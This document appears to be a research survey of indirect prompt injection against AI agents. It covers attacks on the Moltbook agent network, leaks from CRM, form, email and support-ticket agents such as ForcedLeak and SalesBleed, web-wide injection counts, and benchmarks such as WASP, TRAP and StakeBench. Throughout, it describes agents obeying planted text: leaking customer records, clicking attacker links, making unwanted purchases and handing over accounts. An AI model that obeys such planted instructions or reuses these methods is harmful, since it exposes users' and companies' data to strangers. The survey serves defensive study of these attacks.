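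Even so, the experiment is better evidence about active readers than Moltbook's membership figures are. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) gives the site's count of about 1.49 million registered agents at the end of January, only 8,827 of which had posted anything in the paper's sample. Riegler and Gautam suggest that the silent majority could be a dormant botnet that an injection might activate. That would only work for accounts with an agent still fetching posts. Accounts were easy to create, and many of the silent ones may have had no working agent.

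Zenity's count can't be converted into an attack success rate because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. Before the campaign, the team had also tried out drafts on its own test agents and kept the most effective drafts.

Opening a link is also a mild action. It doesn't in itself give anyone control of the agent, and an agent told to browse may do it as part of its job. The experiment doesn't show that the same agents would have run a command or handed over a password. But a request to an outside page can be the first step of a worse attack, as it was in Zenity's attack on Atlas. The team's earlier work also showed that an indirect injection against OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting control of the owner's computer.

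Some agents republished variations of Zenity's posts, which shows that text can spread from one agent to another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could cascade through such a network because one bot's output becomes another's input. For an injection to spread as a worm, each agent would also have to obey the instruction and pass it on intact, and nobody has documented that on Moltbook.

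Attackers with worse intentions were active at the same time. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that drew agents to its threads with an emotional story and, in its other posts, placed instructions meant to make them transfer cryptocurrency. The attack could only work on agents with access to a wallet. Several agents recognized it and warned others in the comments. The researchers could not confirm whether any agent lost money.

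### Why the counts of hostile posts disagree

Four studies have counted hostile material on Moltbook, all from its first weeks. Their best-known percentages look contradictory, mostly because they answer different questions.

| Study | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, January 28–31 | Posts with embedded instructions for agents | 506 posts, or 2.6% |
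| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments, collected from February | Keyword matches in seven categories, including promotion | 13,799 items, or 10.07% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, January 28–February 5 | Matches for prompt injection, as a share of all attacks found | 3.7% of 15,915 attacks |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, January 28–February 13 | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 41,793 posts, or 18.28% |

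The 3.7% that Zhang and colleagues report is a share of attacks. It corresponds to about 590 items, or roughly 0.1% of everything on the site, which looks far lower than the 2.6% that Riegler and Gautam found. Most of that gap comes from differences in how the two studies label attacks. Zhang and colleagues count API injection as a separate category, which makes up 61.5% of their attacks. Riegler and Gautam use a similar term for commands to a website's programming interface, posted in the hope that agents will run them, and the most prolific account among their 506 posts posted such commands. Zhang and colleagues' two categories together total about 10,400 items, or 2.1% of content, if no item is counted twice.

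Small changes in the search patterns also matter. Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix that they scanned the same material for security problems and found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, many times their own figure for prompt injection. One of their examples of prompt injection is a post that reports a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code to exploit it. Publishing this is risky, but the post is closer to a bug report than to an instruction planted for a reader.

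*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) reached 10% by counting a much wider range of content. Its seven categories include advertising and social engineering, and about 65% of the matches in the first of its two collections were attempts to make a model adopt another identity. Only 168 of the 4,209 matches in that collection were direct task commands embedded in content, the category nearest to indirect prompt injection. Those commands made up about 0.35% of the collection. Keyword matching can also pick up posts that only discuss or warn about an attack, which agents on Moltbook often did.

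The study's reputation for depending on one account applies mainly to its first collection, where a single account produced 27% of the matches. For the larger collection, which yielded the 10% figure, Keane gives the account's share as 3.1%. That share is hard to reconcile with the other counts, because 3.1% of 13,799 matches is about 430, and the same account already had 1,137 in the smaller collection. If the larger collection contains the smaller one, the account's share should be at least 8%, which is still far from dominating the total.

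The injection rate rose slightly between Keane's two collections, from 8.8% (4,209 matches in 47,735 items) to 10.07%. Keane instead reports a drop from 18.85% and attributes it to the busy account. The 18.85% figure is unusable as an estimate, and its resemblance to the 18.28% from another study is a coincidence.

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to sort posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious. The model labelled 12.88% of all posts manipulative. This category includes flattery, appeals to fear and hostility to humans, none of which has to include an instruction to an agent. When human experts checked a sample of about 400 posts, they disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad.

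The malicious category is smaller, at 1.48% of the total, and more reliable because a security specialist reviewed the posts in it. But it includes investment scams, phishing and misinformation as well as prompt injections, so the 1.48% figure doesn't measure injection alone either.

Any of these results could change depending on when the posts were collected. On January 31 two accounts, probably under one operator, published 7,179 posts in a few bursts, about 5,000 of them within a single minute. One of the two campaigns, with 1,884 posts, carried an injection that asked agents for votes and follows. Riegler and Gautam stopped collecting that same day, with only 60 posts from one of those accounts. If they had collected the whole campaign, their total of 506 would have been almost five times as large. Moltbook later added a test to block automated posting, but 10a Labs notes that people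 can get around it.

The share of posts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate text, in 13.7% of agents, and one operation posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names. Most of the evidence is consistent with about 1% to 3% of posts in the first weeks carrying instructions aimed at the agents reading them, though the rate for Keane's narrowest category is well below that. An agent that fetches 15 posts at a time would encounter one such post every few visits on average, but floods like the one on January 31 make that average misleading.

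Popularity is an even weaker measure of success. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts averaged 309 points, six times the average of 51 for normal posts. But the four highest-scoring attack posts together had about 2.8 million points. Since the study found at most 15,915 attack posts, those four must account for more than half of all attack-post points, and the typical attack post scored far below the average. Riegler and Gautam also suspected that vote manipulation was behind some of the huge scores they saw, so the votes may not reflect the choices of many separate agents.

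The comments show more directly how agents reacted. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, 4.9% of the responses to attack posts went along with them, 7.5% warned about them or reported them, and another 17% discussed the post as an interesting idea. Comments are an incomplete record of what agents did, since an agent can write that it agrees and do nothing further, or run a command without commenting. Riegler and Gautam nevertheless wrote in their abstract that manipulation between AIs had proved effective. They based this on one account that made most of the attempts in two small categories (17 of 28 and 18 of 21), but these figures don't measure how many attempts succeeded. 10a Labs states that it did not try to measure whether any agent was compromised, which would require records from the owners' computers.

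## What has been shown against agents that handle complaints, sales leads and brand mentions?

A company can keep its agents off Moltbook, but it has to read what its customers write, even when they are angry or dishonest. Researchers have used web forms, emails and support tickets to make business agents hand over customer records. The known cases involving social media, the most famous of which produced a dessert recipe, are much milder.

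### How a complaint gets into the customer database

Suppose a customer posts on X that a new dishwasher has flooded the kitchen, and tags the manufacturer. A social listening tool, which searches public sites for mentions of a company, collects the post. A language model labels it an urgent product fault and writes a one-line summary. The software then opens a case in the company's customer relationship management system (CRM), the database of contacts, purchases and correspondence. It may also queue a draft reply for an employee to approve.

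When the software saves a post from X in the case record, public text becomes part of the company's internal data. It is less obviously a stranger's post in the CRM than it was on X, because it is one field among many, next to an order history that the company compiled itself. An agent that opens the case may receive the post and the order history together. If X later deletes the post, the company may still have its copy.

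A second crossing happens when the company replies. An employee may approve the reply first, or the agent may send it without approval, which is riskier.

A single product can handle everything from reading posts to acting on them. Everything PR describes Sprinklr as a platform for social listening, publishing, customer service and advertising. Companies can also build a similar system from skills, the kind of instruction file that connects agents to Moltbook. In *meta-social-listening* (2026), an audit of one such skill, the security company Snyk warns that the skill has an agent read public reviews and mentions and then reply, escalate or adjust campaigns.

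Information and instructions are even harder to separate in a complaint than in a discussion thread. A customer who complains usually wants something, such as a refund or a call from a manager, and the agent's job is to pass such requests on or grant them. It therefore can't treat every request as an attack and has to work out which ones a stranger is entitled to make. A demand for other customers' addresses would arrive in the same field as a demand for a refund.

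### Three leaks through one sales form

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform on which businesses build agents for sales, marketing and commerce. Its Web-to-Lead feature creates a public form for potential customers and saves their answers in the CRM. In 2025 the security company Noma put instructions into such a form. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent collected email addresses from the CRM and sent them to an outside server.

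Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) reports its severity score as 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce had let one of its trusted domains expire, and an attacker could have registered it to receive the data, so a real theft could easily have gone unnoticed. Noma reported the flaw on July 28, and it was patched by September 8 (Apostol, 2025, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*). Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses.

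In April 2026 Capsule Security showed that text submitted through a public lead form could still steer an Agentforce agent. The agent sent back lead records by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). The 2025 patch had restricted web addresses, but an agent with permission to send email does not need one to leak data. Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific," according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Claw Times, which calls the flaw PipeLeak, reports that Salesforce later made human confirmation the default for email actions.

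Zenity published a third case, SalesBleed, on September 24, 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that the agent read the planted text while routinely processing a lead, and no victim had to click on anything. The agent then sent out company names and deal sizes through a gap in the control that Salesforce uses to remove untrusted links. Zenity said the query tool that retrieved this data could typically reach accounts and contacts too. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished closing the gap on August 18.

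All three attacks entered through the same kind of form, and the fixes that the reports describe all concern how data leaves. Such fixes are worthwhile, since data theft needs a way to send data out. But an agent that does useful work for a sales team has several ways to do that, and Salesforce blocked the ones that researchers had found. The reports don't describe a change that would keep a stranger's form entry out of the context of an agent with access to the CRM.

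None of them identifies a victim either. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) says attackers had exploited Capsule's findings "in practice," but that entry is AI-generated, and the news coverage describes demonstrations by researchers.

### Emails and support tickets

Capsule found a similar flaw in an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents from plain-English instructions. Text in a SharePoint form led that agent to send customer data to an outside email address. Microsoft patched the flaw, which Claw Times calls ShareLeak.

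An earlier test of Copilot Studio used an agent more like the complaint sorter. Microsoft had promoted a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with the tool. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how that agent inspired Zenity to build and attack a simplified replica, without testing McKinsey's own system. The replica read incoming email, looked up missing customer details in a Salesforce CRM and forwarded each request to the right representative.

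Any email could start the agent. In Zenity's *AgentFlayer*, one message from an outsider made it reply with the full contents of an internal file listing account owners, and another made it reply with dozens of customer records. No employee took part in either attack. Zenity reported the problem on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on April 24 and paid an $8,000 bounty.

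Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity's tests suggest that it is mainly a filter that detects injected instructions, and Zenity expects other wordings to get through. Zenity also advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. That works for an internal mailbox, but a complaints desk that accepted only known senders would reject many legitimate complaints.

Many companies automatically turn outside text into internal records. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, and hundreds of email systems that open a ticket in the issue tracker Jira whenever a message arrives. These figures count systems an outsider can write to, but don't measure how many would follow planted instructions. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes how Zenity,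 at the Black Hat conference in 2025, used planted CRM entries to redirect customer contacts in Salesforce Einstein to attacker-controlled domains. An agent that can edit records can therefore do harm without sending any data out itself.

Supabase hosts databases, and its connector lets AI coding tools such as Cursor query them. In a 2025 demonstration, researchers at General Analysis set up a database of support tickets and had a developer ask Cursor to list the latest ones. Cursor followed instructions contained in one ticket and copied private data from elsewhere in the database into that ticket, where the person who filed the ticket could read it.

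The database had rules about which rows each user could see, but Willison (2025) explains that the assistant connected with an elevated role that bypasses them, and that this single connector supplied all three parts of his trifecta. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) presents the attack as a scenario that somebody could create with a default setup. The company's engineers said they were working on permissions that distinguish reading from writing, clearer warnings and a detector for injections, which they conceded would not be a perfect solution. With read-only access, the assistant could still have followed the instructions in the ticket, but it could not have written the answer there.

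Reports about customer-service agents often describe direct rather than indirect injection. Tenable (2025) typed requests to a test booking agent and got a trip for $0. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes a researcher who earned over $50,000 in bounties, partly for making support chatbots send phishing emails from a company's own address.

In the case with actual victims, people asked Meta's support agent in June 2026 to link other users' Instagram accounts to their own email addresses, and it did, according to AI Productivity's *Meta's AI Agent Handed Over Instagram Accounts to Attackers*. The attack needed no planted instructions, and better injection detection would not have helped, because the agent apparently never checked whether the person asking owned the account.

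### The recruiters' flan recipe

Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that AI was writing the recruiting messages he received on LinkedIn. In 2025 he added a hidden request to his profile, addressed to any language model that read it. The Daily Dot's *Can’t believe this actually works* (2025) reports that a recruiter soon sent him an email containing a recipe for flan.

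The evidence is screenshots that Mattis posted. NDTV calls them clear proof that an AI system wrote the message, although a recruiter who noticed the request could have added a recipe as a joke. A similar case in May 2026 makes automation the more likely explanation. Tom's Hardware describes a user whose LinkedIn profile led recruiters' messages to address him as a lord in imitation Old English.

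Both users changed what a company's software sent to an outsider under a recruiter's name. Neither report says whether the software could also reach anything private, such as a candidate database, or mentions a fix by LinkedIn or the makers of the recruiting tools.

### From forms to posts

The LinkedIn profile is the only social media content among these cases.

| Case | What the agent read | What it could reach | Fix |
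|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Public sales form | CRM data, an outside server | Block on untrusted web addresses; expired domain recovered |
| PipeLeak, 2026 | Public sales form | Lead records, outgoing email | Patch; later, human confirmation by default |
| SalesBleed, 2026 | Public sales form | CRM data, links in its output | Gap in the link control closed |
| ShareLeak, 2026 | SharePoint form | Customer data, outgoing email | Microsoft patch |
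| Copilot Studio replica, 2025 | Email from anyone | Internal file, CRM, outgoing email | Apparently a filter for injected instructions |
| Supabase, 2025 | Support ticket | Private tables, the ticket itself | Finer permissions, warnings and a detector, all in progress |
| LinkedIn profile, 2025 | **Social content:** a user's profile | Outgoing messages; other access unknown | None reported |

The form and ticket attacks also apply to social media once a post becomes a record. An agent that reads a case in the CRM receives the customer's words as text, whether they came from a form or from X. If it can also query other customers' records and send data out, it has the combination that Noma, Capsule and Zenity exploited. The Supabase attack is especially relevant because it returned the stolen data in the ticket, much as the attack on Comet returned it in a Reddit thread. A public reply to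 a complaint could return stolen data in the same way.

The published tests show that a stranger's text is dangerous once such an agent reads it, but they don't show how often a hostile post would reach the agent intact through a commercial listening product. A web form stores what the visitor typed, while a listening tool may shorten a post, drop its formatting or pass on only a label and a summary, any of which could destroy an instruction by accident. Other people can also see a public post and report it, whereas only the company sees a form entry.

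No public report describes anyone using a post to steer a brand-monitoring agent, but there are warnings. Snyk's *tracking-brand-sentiment-across-platforms* (2026) flags a skill that collects posts from X, Reddit and TikTok and puts them into an agent's context. In *The Dark Side of AI-Powered Social Media Tools*, Penn cautions marketers that automated commenting tools may leave messages the marketers never intended. The nearest actual incident is the remoteli.io bot of 2022, which monitored a topic rather than a brand.

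The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. Mattis learned that his request had worked because the recruiter's message came back to him. Someone who planted an instruction for a brand monitor would usually see nothing, since its report goes to a private Slack channel. The company's staff might not notice either, because the report would look normal.

### When only the report is wrong

In most of the cases above, the attacker hijacks the agent to leak data or take some other action. An attacker can also skew what the agent reports, so that the company harms itself by acting on a false conclusion. The company might miss a dangerous fault, or apologize for one that doesn't exist. This can happen even if the agent has no access to tools or private data and can only write summaries.

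A test at the Dutch bank Bunq shows that a summary can be harmful. The security company Blue41 sent a customer account €0.02 with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant replied with a personalized phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, note that the attacker needed no access to the customer's device. The message was persuasive because it appeared in the bank's own app, and a brand monitor's report has similar credibility with the staff who commissioned it.

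Those staff often can't check the report by reading everything themselves. In *Can you Trust AI in a Crisis?*, Paul Quigley of Sprout Social gives the volume as two million news articles a month and millions of social media posts.

Fake posts can skew a report without any injection, but the attacker needs many of them. If 60 of 400 posts about a dishwasher in one week mention leaks, or 15%, an attacker would have to add 800 posts that don't mention them to bring that share down to 5%. If the model reads all the posts together and follows an instruction in one of them, that post could remove all mention of leaks from the summary. A plain keyword count would still find the 60 posts, so staff who compared it with the summary might notice the omission.

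People already skew chatbot output by posting in volume. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes marketing firms that used AI agents to flood Reddit with promotional posts so that chatbots would repeat them. A brand monitor that reads Reddit would take in the same posts. A filter for injected instructions would not catch them, because false or unrepresentative posts can skew the results without containing any instructions.

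Businesses have also tried to skew AI output with instructions. Microsoft (2026) found links on websites that, when clicked, try to plant a lasting bias in the visitor's AI assistant. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, though the count doesn't measure how many recommendations changed. These attempts relied on a click and on the assistant's memory, so they are only indirect evidence about social media posts. They do show that companies with products to sell, as well as criminals and security researchers, have a motive to write instructions for other people's AI systems.

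## How often do such instructions appear online, and how often do agents obey them?

Site operators wrote most of the instructions for AI systems that researchers have found on the open web, and commenters wrote very few. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

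### Who writes the instructions, and why

The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections from earlier research and their own variations. An automated search for these phrases in every page and its HTTP headers, the lines a server sends before the page itself, found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and articles that only quote an injection, so two reviewers checked the matches by hand, judging near-identical ones as a group. They accepted matches in headers without further review because such phrases have no ordinary purpose there.

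The reviewers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The rate was far higher on Moltbook, where roughly 1% to 3% of posts contained injections in the site's first weeks.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of content such as job ads | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
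| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Comments account for a very small share of the injections but 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%. A site operator can put the same line on thousands of pages by changing one setting, while a commenter writes on one page at a time. The job ads are also relevant to social platforms because outsiders write them and someone else's site displays them. Together, comments and job ads contain 19.4% of the injections.

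To study the aims behind the text, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They had searched these services for the phrases directly, so the additions say nothing about frequency. Some of the 15,387 injections in the full set had more than one aim:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, nearly always by making it produce nonsense.
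- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text.
- 3,096 tried to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word.
- 2,632 told the system to drop its task for no clear purpose.
- 1,521 tried to improve a reputation, such as that of a product or a job candidate.
- 13, on ten hosts, tried to steal data.

The researchers class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive. But much of the disruption may also be defensive, because it mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, and site operators wrote most of the instructions in the full set. A publisher who objects to scraping, for example, might well try to corrupt the scraped copies of its articles.

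About half of these injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers, so they would never reach a browsing agent that works from a screenshot or the accessibility tree. The injections also tend to be old. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one then.

### What a phrase search misses

Searching for known phrases finds text that resembles known attacks, but it misses instructions that are reworded, disguised or put into an image, and it usually misses those written in another language. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections openly tell the model to abandon its task, but this figure partly reflects their method, because many of their search phrases were commands of that kind.

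Social media is the larger gap in the data for this subject. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers, and Google names LinkedIn, Facebook and X among the platforms Common Crawl mostly leaves out. The 1.8% therefore describes comments on blogs, forums and other open sites. A site can also show an AI agent different text than it shows a crawler. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for these reasons.

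A phrase search can also miss spam that contains no instruction. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, researchers found in 2026 that 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Quora could make AI systems repeat spam fairly consistently.

Phrase searches can also overcount injections. *The Substring Trap* describes a scan of 207,391 posts by AI agents in which correcting a matching error cut the measured injection rate from 9.87% to 1.48%.

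### What security companies found in 2026

In *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 report, Google describes searching Common Crawl for known phrases. It used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and people then reviewed the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. Few were attempts to steal data, and those showed little skill.

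Google also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the number of cases, so the increase is useful to know but doesn't show how common the attacks are. The rise could be from 100 to 132, for example, or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March that attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its detections, second only to attempts to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. In the set that Khodayari and colleagues collected, destructive commands made up only about 1%. Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring, which is more likely than a general crawl to pick up malicious sites, and it gave no total. One of its cases was a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, apparently meant to get past an AI system that reviews ads. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case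 in which this had worked.

Other companies looked for individual attacks and did not estimate a rate. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live examples that the security company Forcepoint found. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of text across several domains as a sign of organized tools.

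Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler had documented by July. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings so that agents would find their pages.

These counts depend heavily on the definition of an injection. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, searched 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 header injections in a sample about five and a half times as large. They counted each page separately and accepted every header match, so the two results may be closer than they look.

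None of these scans covers the big social networks. Google said it was saving social media for a separate study.

### How models respond to the text already online

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had collected worked. They picked 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. They gave each model each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and read every answer.

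| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed 8% of the injections, the highest rate. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in that format. The researchers' explanation is that most of these injections are in hidden parts of a page. HTML shows the model that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible element, but in plain text the sentence looks like part of the article.

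They warn that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some runs failed when pages were too long for the model to take in. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for full responses. The true correction could be somewhat larger, since small models were the most likely both to obey and to fail on long pages. But the snapshot had few failures and the same 1.1% rate, so page structure does seem to help.

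Seeing the markup would probably help a model less with a social media post, because an ordinary comment is visible to everyone and its markup contains nothing suspicious. Many business agents also receive posts as plain text through a data connection, and models obeyed injected instructions most often in that format.

In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's answer doesn't prove that the agent ignored the instruction.

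These trials measure how models handle the injections already on the web, most of which are crude and aimed at scrapers. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools to misuse. A determined attacker would write injections for a particular agent and task, and three other tests simulate that more closely.

### Tests on copies of real sites

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses working copies of Reddit and the software-development site GitLab. The attacker has no inside knowledge of the agent and only the powers of an ordinary user, who can write a post, a comment or a report of a software problem.

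In each test, the user asks the agent to do something simple, such as commenting on a post. On the Reddit copy, the attacker's goals include deleting the user's post, changing the account's email address, sending a phishing message and revealing whom the user has blocked. The testers start the agent on the page with the planted text, then measure whether it starts following the attacker's instructions and whether it achieves the attacker's goal.

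*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of six sites, including LinkedIn, Gmail and Amazon. Each model was run on all 630 combinations of 18 ordinary tasks and 35 planted texts. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to another site.

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced StakeBench, a benchmark set in a copy of an online shop. The attacker can write reviews, set their ratings and edit a seller's product information. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes an action, such as making an unwanted purchase, canceling an order or disclosing personal data. The researchers tested two existing browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models.

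| Test | Where the planted text was | What counted as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Real web pages | The model followed the text instead of summarizing | 0.2% to 3.9% by page format; 8% for small models on plain text |
| Evtimov and colleagues, WASP | Posts, comments and problem reports | The agent started to follow the attacker | 16% to 86% |
| The same WASP runs | The same | The agent achieved the attacker's goal | 0% to 17% |
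| Korgul and colleagues, TRAP | Editable text on six site copies | The agent clicked once | 25% on average; 13% to 43% by model |
| Wang and colleagues, StakeBench | Shop reviews, ratings and product information | The agent carried out the harmful action | 42% to 69% by agent and model |

### Why the rates run from under 1% to over 60%

WASP shows most clearly how much the definition of success matters, because it measured in the same runs how often agents started to follow the attacker's instructions and how often they finished. OpenAI's o1 started in 85.7% of cases and finished in 16.7%. The four other models in the May 2025 summary of results started in 23% to 51% of cases and finished in fewer than 4%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 84, so the highest completion rate probably represents only 14 successful attacks.

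Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap to agents that were not yet capable enough to finish the attacker's task. This protected users only temporarily, because agents that get better at the user's work also get better at the attacker's. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the completion rates are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

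Limited skill may also explain some low rates in TRAP. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick clicked in only 17% of the tests, the lowest rate after GPT-5's 13%, but it completed just 22% of its ordinary tasks without an attack. GPT-5 completed 89%, so its low click rate is better evidence of resistance. In one StakeBench experiment, an attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs when the agent started at the planted text and in 70.8% when it had to find the text itself. StakeBench attributes the difference to agents that failed before reaching the attack.

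TRAP counts a single click as a successful attack, which is easier to achieve than a completed theft. The click is still serious, as in Zenity's attack on Atlas, because everything the agent reads next comes from the attacker.

The agent's software can matter as much as the model. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 13% of the time in TRAP and 42% or 53% of the time in StakeBench, depending on the agent. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 30% in TRAP and 54% or 69% in StakeBench. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that no single cause explains these gaps, but agents can be compared directly within StakeBench. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini there raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse. A model's rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed against a product built on it.

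How often agents obey planted text also depends on where it appears and how well it fits the task. In TRAP's copy of LinkedIn, users asked the agent to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. Across the three open-source models, planted text worked in 1% to 4% of tests when it was in a random feed post and in 7% to 9% when it was in the candidate's own post. It worked in 52% to 59% of tests when it was in the "About" section of the candidate's profile, where the agent was likely to look for its answer.

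These are the figures closest to social feeds, but they don't show that feed posts are safe. An agent checking a candidate's profile has little reason to study the feed, whereas a timeline summarizer has to read every post. For the summarizer, a feed post may be more like the profile text in TRAP.

StakeBench found a similar effect in shopping. Text promoting a product in the category the user wanted succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. For a product in a different category, the rates fell to 31% and 28%. Some of the same-category purchases might have happened without the promotional text, since an agent choosing between similar products will sometimes pick the promoted one anyway. Such attacks are also hard for users to notice, since those aimed at the shopper succeeded about half the time but disrupted the shopper's task in fewer than a fifth of runs.

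TRAP's average needs another correction for social media, because buttons produced 77.5% of its successful attacks. Platforms generally let users post text and links but not working buttons, so the figures for links are more relevant to a comment thread. If the tests were split evenly between the two forms, links succeeded about 11% of the time and buttons about 39%. A direct comparison on the Gmail copy found a larger gap, with 6% to 9% for links and 46% to 66% for buttons.

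All four tests used a fixed set of texts. This allows fair comparison between agents, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure and try again. A developer can also train a model on a published set, and a low score may then show only that the model recognizes those examples. Wang and colleagues used trial runs on other models to choose their final StakeBench attacks. Their stated criteria were realism, variety and a clear measure of success, but this process may have favored attacks that work, which would overstate how often agents obey.

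The rows in the table measure different things, and the models named in WASP, TRAP and StakeBench all came out in 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show a trend from 2025 to 2026. Developers publish separate rates for their newest models.

### When a small rate adds up

A timeline summarizer may read many hostile posts over its lifetime, so even a small chance of obeying each one can mean a high overall risk. If an agent obeys 1% of them and each attempt is independent, the chance that it resists 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that it obeys at least one is therefore about 63%.

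Real attempts are not independent. An agent that ignores a post today will probably ignore it tomorrow, and one that rejects a trick may reject every copy of it. Copies are common, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. In an extreme case, an average compliance rate of 1% could mean that one agent in 100 always obeys and the other 99 never do. A user's risk would then stay at 1%, however many posts their agent read.

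An attacker who learns from failures raises the risk, because the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. The 63% figure illustrates how quickly risk can grow, and the real risk could be well below or above it.

Whether agents' outcomes are independent matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which user falls victim. If 100,000 agents each read one hostile post and 1% obey on average, the attacker can expect 1,000 successes either way. A single comment in a popular thread can reach 100,000 readers.

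## Do training, filters and warning labels stop the attack?

Developers have three main ways to make an agent safer without limiting what it may read or do. They can train its model to give a stranger's text less authority than the user's request, mark that text as untrusted, or screen each page with a separate detector. All three lower the attack success rate, but none guarantees that a hostile post will fail. A post that the detector misses still enters the model's context, and nothing forces the model to ignore it.

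### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers train a model against injection on tasks in which a page or a tool's output contains a planted instruction. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the answers that finished the user's task more likely and the answers that followed the planted text less likely. The aim is to have the model rank instructions by source, with the developer's standing instructions first, the user's request second and anything the agent reads last. This ranking is often called an instruction hierarchy. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) lists such training among the defenses of both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models.

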